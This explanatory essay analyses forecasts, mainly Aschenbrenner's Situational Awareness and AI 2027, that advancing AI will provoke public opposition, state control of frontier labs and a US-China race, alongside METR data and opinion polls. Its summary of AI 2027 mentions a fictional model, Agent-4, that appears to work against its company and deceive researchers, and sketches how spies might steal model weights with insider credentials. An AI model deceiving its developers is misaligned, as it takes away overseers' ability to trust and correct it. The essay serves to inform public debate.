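# How the public, governments and the US-China rivalry are expected to respond to advancing AI

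## What is predicted, and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, solve mathematical problems and find weaknesses in computer networks. Several forecasters have set out how they expect voters, governments and armed forces to respond if these systems keep improving. Their accounts differ in dates and emphasis. Put together, they make a chain of four steps:

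1. AI becomes much more capable, and people outside the companies notice.
2. The public grows afraid of AI and turns against it.
3. The government takes control of the leading AI projects.
4. The United States and China come to treat AI as a military contest.

Forecasters expect each step to lead to the next. A frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, makes AI a political issue instead of a subject for specialists. Frightened people then want someone accountable in charge. A government that has taken charge of such a powerful technology will want it for its armed forces, and the rival government will respond in kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published one of the best-known versions of this forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some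 form of government project to build human-level AI.

A sequence like this is less likely than any single step in it. If the first step had an 80% chance of happening, and each later step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 40%. But the steps can occur separately or in another order.

The public can turn against AI before it fears powerful machines. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* traces the American backlash of 2026 to worries about electricity prices and jobs. Officials may also act before voters do. Aschenbrenner wrote about fear in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings but said little about public opinion. Rivalry with China could come first and cause a government takeover of AI companies, since he thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside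 American AI companies would be a major part of the trigger. Military use does not require a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was using Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, which remained in private hands, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

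Whether one step comes true therefore doesn't settle whether the rest of the chain is right. For example, people who fight a data centre over their electricity bills oppose AI in a sense, but their opposition is weak evidence that rising AI capability frightens the public.

### The basic terms

A frontier AI project is a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models of its time. There is no agreed public measure of which models qualify. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding this, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

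Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) uses a similar test, which is whether AI can complete complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability that would follow if AI took over improving AI, because each generation of systems would build a better one that did the research faster. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs making a decade's advances in a year. Many writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, and the Cairo Review points out that nobody has clearly defined the moment when it takes off.

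Since September 2026 "super intelligence" has also had a quite different, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now the new term has the same scope as the old one in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that scope as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which would include a spam filter. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that the president was borrowing an existing technical term, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) expected confusion because today's models are nowhere near what researchers mean by it.

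According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order does not bind private parties or change any statute. It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Meanwhile, the usage has spread through the government. The Justice Department announced a "Super Intelligence Task Force" on 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 28 November Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. An American official who speaks of leading China in "super intelligence" may therefore mean chatbots, drones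 or superintelligence proper.

A frontier AI project has two assets that others want, model weights and compute. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the chips and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. A spy can steal weights without the owner noticing. Data centres stay in one place, so a government can count them, cut off their power or bomb them. Compute is also expensive. Anthropic alone has committed nearly $900 billion to computing partners, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

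Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership or operation to the state. Soft nationalization is growing state control over private AI companies through contracts, rules, stakes and security demands, without a transfer of ownership. The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure more precise questions, such as who has custody of a model, who may release it and who has the final decision. By that standard, a government could control a company it does not own. Aschenbrenner allows for this too, saying that his government project might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This range of meanings makes the third step harder to test, because it covers events as different as a state seizure of OpenAI and compulsory safety tests.

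An arms race is competition in which each of two rivals builds up military power because the other does. Competition for customers between two countries' companies is not by itself an arms race. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, finds even the word "race" unsatisfactory because it suggests a finish line, a loser, and a winner with a decisive edge. Such an edge is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate to every rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a similar idea. He writes in his chapter summaries, reproduced by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage.

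The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, doubts that such an advantage would last. Chinese companies trail the American ones, but not by years, and Wang expects them to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence first. Unless the advantage takes effect at once, the United States might lose its monopoly as it lost the one on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen argues that it mattered greatly who had the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race in the strong sense then depends on whether it would outclass nuclear weapons, and on whether the situation of the United States and China is more like the Second World War or the Cold War. The fourth step of the chain would still hold if a decisive strategic advantage were unattainable, as long as both governments believed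 it was attainable.

### How fast AI advanced in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up, also with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is better known for a chart of "time horizons", which showed the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. In an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed publicly available models on abilities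 relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work needed judgment. When METR had the models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

People who follow these numbers closely disagree about what they imply. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the Anthropic report and concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, while granting that the extrapolation is naive. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and the tasks AI can manage are much shorter. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside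 OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

The time horizon also has problems as a measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

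The first step of the chain also depends on how much of the advance outsiders can see, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure on a comparable index was 1.9, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore learned of the speed-up but had to take METR's word for most of the reasons behind it.

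### Who builds frontier AI, and who owns it

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with an offering of $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). News reports called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes larger groups that also have other businesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought shares in a private placement. OpenAI has not gone public but is considering doing so in 2027, according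 to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, a listed internet company that makes the Qwen models. The Cairo Review describes the Chinese field as a mix of private and "quasi-private" firms that the state steers but does not own outright.

The third step, in its strict form, has therefore not happened in either country. Ownership also affects how it could happen. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A government that wanted to buy the whole company would have to pay about that much, and one that tried to take it for less would face lawsuits from shareholders. Controlling a company through contracts and security rules costs far less.

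### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the chain often mix up three questions: whether a step will happen, whether it would be good, and whether predicting it makes it more likely.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the government will take over, is "not normative, but descriptive". That prediction can be tested against events, but he also spends much of the chapter arguing that the government *should* take over. He writes that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive ought to have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. He calls the government project the only sane option, and adds that if it is inevitable, earlier seems better. A reader could accept either the forecast or the recommendation and reject the other. The forecast depends on how officials behave under pressure, while the recommendation depends on how a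 government project compares with the alternatives, including private control under stricter law.

The effect of the prediction is harder to judge. The Cairo Review describes how it might work. American AI executives liken their technology to nuclear weapons. Officials in Beijing, who already assume that these companies and the US government are closely intertwined, take the comparison as a sign of Washington's intentions and draw their own companies closer to the state. American analysts then read the Chinese measures as proof that China's AI companies are effectively nationalized, which strengthens the case for government control in the US. Jensen Huang, who then led the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the nuclear comparison. He had a commercial interest in doing so, but that does not invalidate his objection that Nvidia's chips are also used in video games and medical imaging.

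Warnings of a dangerous contest can also encourage cooperation, because people who expect one have more reason to want an international body for AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested such a body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that might include China. Chinese analysts also point to actions as well as talk, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and the Anthropic engineers who work inside the NSA. Beijing could have drawn the same conclusion from those facts even if nobody had published a forecast.

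## Two scenarios that set out the prediction in detail

The two fullest versions of the prediction are Aschenbrenner's essay series of June 2024 and a month-by-month story that five forecasters published in April 2025. In both, the US government gains a large say in the country's leading AI project during a dangerous contest with China. The two differ on how this happens and on whether the United States should race.

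### *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that more chips and better algorithms would together amount to about 100,000 times more computing power in the four years to the end of 2027. A jump of that size had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He argued that another such jump could well produce models that do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

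His political dates follow from this. He expects officials in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects the government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion to come in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. December 2026 is at the very start of the period he gives for the project, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

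Aschenbrenner's main example of a slow government moving fast is Covid-19. In late February 2020 he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. The response was late and crude, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course over a longer period. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 produced only a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

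Washington eventually mobilized in both of these cases, so they show that it can act suddenly but not how often it fails to act. Scientists saw climate change coming, but it produced no Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner himself cites the poor record of climate treaties when he dismisses the idea of an AI treaty. Whether Washington responds to AI as it would to a pandemic or as it has to climate change probably depends on whether there is an unmistakable event. Aschenbrenner expects one, and suggests it could be an AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own.

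He is flexible about the form of state control. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might set up a joint venture. The developers would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and he wants the Senate to confirm its leaders, because in the 1940s Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He concedes that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make nuclear components but are not allowed to possess a finished bomb.

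The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" explains why Aschenbrenner thinks the stakes will seem so high. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as great an advantage as the coalition had. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of a few months might be enough. He also expects that the side in the lead could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for example by using better sensors to find its submarines. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

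He also argues that China is still in the contest despite American export controls. By his estimate, Chinese chips were only two to three times worse for the money than equivalent Nvidia chips. In the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China was behind on algorithms, but he expected it to steal them unless American companies improved their security.

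Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as a safety measure, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check whether its systems are under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He therefore wants the United States to pull clearly ahead and only then offer China a deal, in which China would accept restraint in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could secretly restart its programme and gain a decisive advantage within months.

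### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean tell a story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The five drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

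China's government acts first, in mid-2026, when the country has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader distrusts software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to nationalize AI research. Public opinion plays no part in the decision. Companies begin sharing their findings, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The state builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of new chips there.

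In late 2026 AI begins to take some American jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. No policy changes as a result. Meanwhile, the Defense Department quietly gives OpenBrain more work.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic research. OpenBrain keeps the model from the public but shows it to the government in February. Officials are most interested in its hacking skills. Advisers from the technology industry talk the president out of nationalizing the company, and he settles for stricter security terms in its military contract. The terms come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. *AI 2027* suggests they could use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the weights from each, with the active part of the operation taking less than two hours. The president responds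 with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has by then moved 40% of its AI computing power into the Tianwan zone and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of its next model. 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. In August the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China. Officials draw up a plan to seize weaker American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China is losing and wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

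The backlash comes in October, when a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to manage OpenBrain together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. This is a soft nationalization in which the company keeps its owners and most of its leadership.

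The committee then has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. Some researchers say it must, because the project depends on a system that may be deceiving them. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits here into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the outcomes on the Effective Altruism Forum as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

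Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the one they found most plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, praises the scenario but considers only the race ending realistic. It says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

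### What moves the governments, and whether to race

Voters play almost no part in Aschenbrenner's account, where officials act out of their own fear of AI and of China. In *AI 2027* voters are hostile, but for most of a year their hostility gets them little except job training. The leaked memo then brings in Congress and forces the White House to show that somebody is in charge. But the White House is already getting nervous before the leak, and *AI 2027* gives three motives for tighter control: fear that the AI is disloyal, fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and ordinary worries such as job losses. Without the backlash, some kind of government oversight would still be likely, perhaps a little later.

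So neither scenario strongly supports the link between public fear and government control. *AI 2027* also departs from the usual order of events, because the military contest is under way by February 2027, eight months before the backlash and the Oversight Committee.

The two scenarios disagree more sharply about racing. Both treat a two-month lead as terribly dangerous. Aschenbrenner's remedy is a longer lead. In *AI 2027*, the lead is the reason nobody will stop. When researchers ask for a pause in September, and again in October, they are told that DeepCent is two months behind. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the story shows what happens when a government secures its AI companies too late, since the theft comes before most of the security measures. But his argument also depends on the leading country being willing to slow down and use its lead for safety work. The officials in *AI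 2027* prefer to keep their lead. If real officials would do the same, a longer lead would improve safety much less than he thinks.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they do not recommend either ending as a plan. By July 2026 they were calling for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal resembles the treaty that Aschenbrenner ruled out.

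Other critics object to Aschenbrenner's essay as a political act. *Against Aschenbrenner*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account is "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it describes. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that the world failed to eliminate threats to humanity in the 20th century because governments treated them as matters of national defence. This is a reason to be careful about repeating the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false, since the forecast would come true if Aschenbrenner's essay persuaded officials to race.

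### Why detailed stories persuade too easily

The main objection to such scenarios is that each added event lowers the probability of the whole, as in the four-step chain, and these scenarios contain many more events. Yet added detail often makes a story feel *more* likely, because each event seems to explain the next. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The full story in *AI 2027* is unlikely to happen, even if each event in it is likely. In six of its political events, China merges its AI research, its spies steal the weights, the United States retaliates, a whistleblower leaks a memo, the public revolts, and the government joins the management of the company. If each has a 70% chance of happening once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all six is about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power). If each also has only a 50% chance of coming within a few months of its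 date in the story, the chance of the whole dated sequence falls to about 0.2%. These percentages are illustrative, but other reasonable ones would give a similar result.

A government takeover is more likely than any single scenario that describes one, because it could follow a theft, a leak, or an attack that no scenario describes. If there were three independent routes, each with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one led to government control would be about 66%. The objection, though strong against a particular scenario, is therefore much weaker against the general claim that the scenario illustrates.

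Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is still useful to work out specific possibilities in detail, even unlikely ones. The aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. *AI 2027* compares this to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which help planners notice connections they would otherwise miss. A concrete story also lets people check years later who was right. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios.

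This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't help readers much in deciding how far to believe one. For that, the team points to Kokotajlo's record. In a rougher scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping export controls on AI chips. He also got many things wrong, and of the successes the team lists, only the export controls were a political prediction. The team considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and considers it plausible that AI could improve up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than the scenario describes.

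### How the forecasts have held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. One of the two later wrote in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

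The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, and the graders didn't want that subject to dominate. Progress in METR's time horizons almost exactly matched the path that the team's model had produced in April 2025, but it was only 66% as fast as the path on the team's published graph, because the graph contained an error.

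In the story, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65% of the original pace, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

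Some later evidence looks closer to the original schedule. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The figures are similar, although METR compared the company with its own past and the scenario compares research with and without AI. In the scenario, the leading company is also worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, and investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in November.

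None of this tests the political half of the story, which had hardly begun in 2025, but one technical error matters for it. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while the graders put the real gap between the top companies at two months at most. A government can't control frontier AI through a committee at one company if several others are just as advanced.

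So far, Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have also fared better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by late May 2026 most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or had evidence in their favour. Contrary to his political forecasts, the developers had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), from the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade in importance. This error weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, because locking down American companies protects less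 if anyone can download a model nearly as good.

Political events are also harder to grade than technical ones. A test score can rise at 65% of the predicted speed, but a theft or leak either happens or doesn't, and one that hasn't happened yet may only be late. The largest political event that *AI 2027* places in 2026 is the start of China's nationalization of AI research. China had not nationalized its developers by December, though in the story merging them takes a year.

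## How advancing AI produces public opposition

The second step of the chain, in which the public comes to fear and oppose AI, doesn't follow automatically from the first. Computers became vastly more powerful between 1980 and 2020, and most people didn't want to stop them. But nuclear power met fierce opposition in many countries, and much of the research on why people fear some technologies and not others grew out of that experience.

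### What makes a technology frightening

The standard account comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, which reviewed studies in which ordinary people rated dozens of hazards on a list of qualities. Two broad factors explained most of the ratings. "Dread" is high for hazards that people feel unable to control, that could kill many at once, and whose benefits go to somebody else. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more, and the more of it a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings instead followed annual deaths. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

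Slovic also argued that the effect of an accident depends on what people think it reveals. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it cost the nuclear industry far more than the damage to one reactor because many Americans took it as a sign that the engineers were not in control.

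AI fits the description of dread well. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 Americans said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to replace him told the pollsters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many people also expect the benefits to go to others. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 54% saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

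Unfamiliarity explains less of the opposition. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Concern stayed the same on Pew's main measure, though it should have fallen if people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar. People who say they know a lot about AI are also more worried about it. In a March poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very excited about AI (12% compared with 3%).

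One explanation is that "AI" means two different things to the same person: a chatbot, which is a familiar tool that people choose to use, and a future system that takes millions of jobs or escapes its makers, which nobody has experienced and few feel they have chosen. Slovic's theory explains why the future system would frighten people more. But his studies mostly compared hazards with one another, so they don't show how quickly fear grows as a single technology improves. Measuring that requires polls that repeat the same question.

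### How American opinion has changed

Pew Research Center has the longest useful series of polls. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

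AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but the overall level of concern hardly changed, which fits the prediction poorly. The release of a product that anyone could try seems to have affected concern much more than the later gains in capability.

Although the total stayed flat, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans between 2023 and 2026. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. President Trump favours fast development and has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", so party loyalty probably explains some of the shift. If it does, a change of president could affect opinion as much as a change in the technology.

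Other series show a clearer rise over the past year. In a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, compared with 44% and 38% in April 2025. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey of 3,270 adults on 4–11 May 2026, 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also gives a figure of 40% for 2023, so the rise only reversed an earlier improvement. The exception is adults under 30, among whom the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

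Majorities also think AI is developing too fast. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,549 adult citizens on 9–11 May, 71% said so, while 2% said it was moving too slowly. The figure was 65% on a similar question about three weeks later and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. Few want a complete stop, though. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll released on 30 September, offered four choices about the pace of development. Of those polled, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

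The best-known poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted for the institute by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or should be developed only once its makers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Before answering, respondents read a description saying that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits. Most respondents had probably never considered the subject before, so the 64% is better evidence of how Americans respond to a short briefing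 than of a view they already held.

Opposition has not grown everywhere AI has advanced. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford data cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). People in other countries have access to much the same models as Americans do, so advancing AI can't be enough on its own to cause public hostility. Local conditions, such as trust in companies and job prospects, must matter too.

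Still, people in other Western countries also worry about AI. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, including the United States, on 13–15 September 2026. In each country, 45–51% favoured a pause in developing more powerful systems and 31–40% wanted to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

### What people object to

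Job loss is the most widely expected harm. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all.

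Electricity bills concern fewer people but affect them more directly. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Of these opponents, 72% (nearly half of all adults) cited electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Respondents chose from a list of three reasons, so the poll does not show how many would have thought of electricity unprompted.

Distrust of the people who own and run AI companies is about as common as fear for jobs. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In March, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Opinion was less negative about AI's effect on daily life in general, and much less negative about its effect on health care, where the public was evenly split.

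Catastrophe is harder to compare with these, because the answers depend so much on the question's wording. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. The statement came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but YouGov did not attribute it to him. At almost the same time, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to make humanity extinct, and 27% thought it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

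| Subject | Response | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | 79% | Gallup, May 2026 |
| Jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 71% | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| Jobs | High risk that AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |
| Jobs | Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | 30% | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 |
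| Catastrophe | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Catastrophe | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |
| Catastrophe | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| Catastrophe | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22% | YouGov, May–June 2026 |

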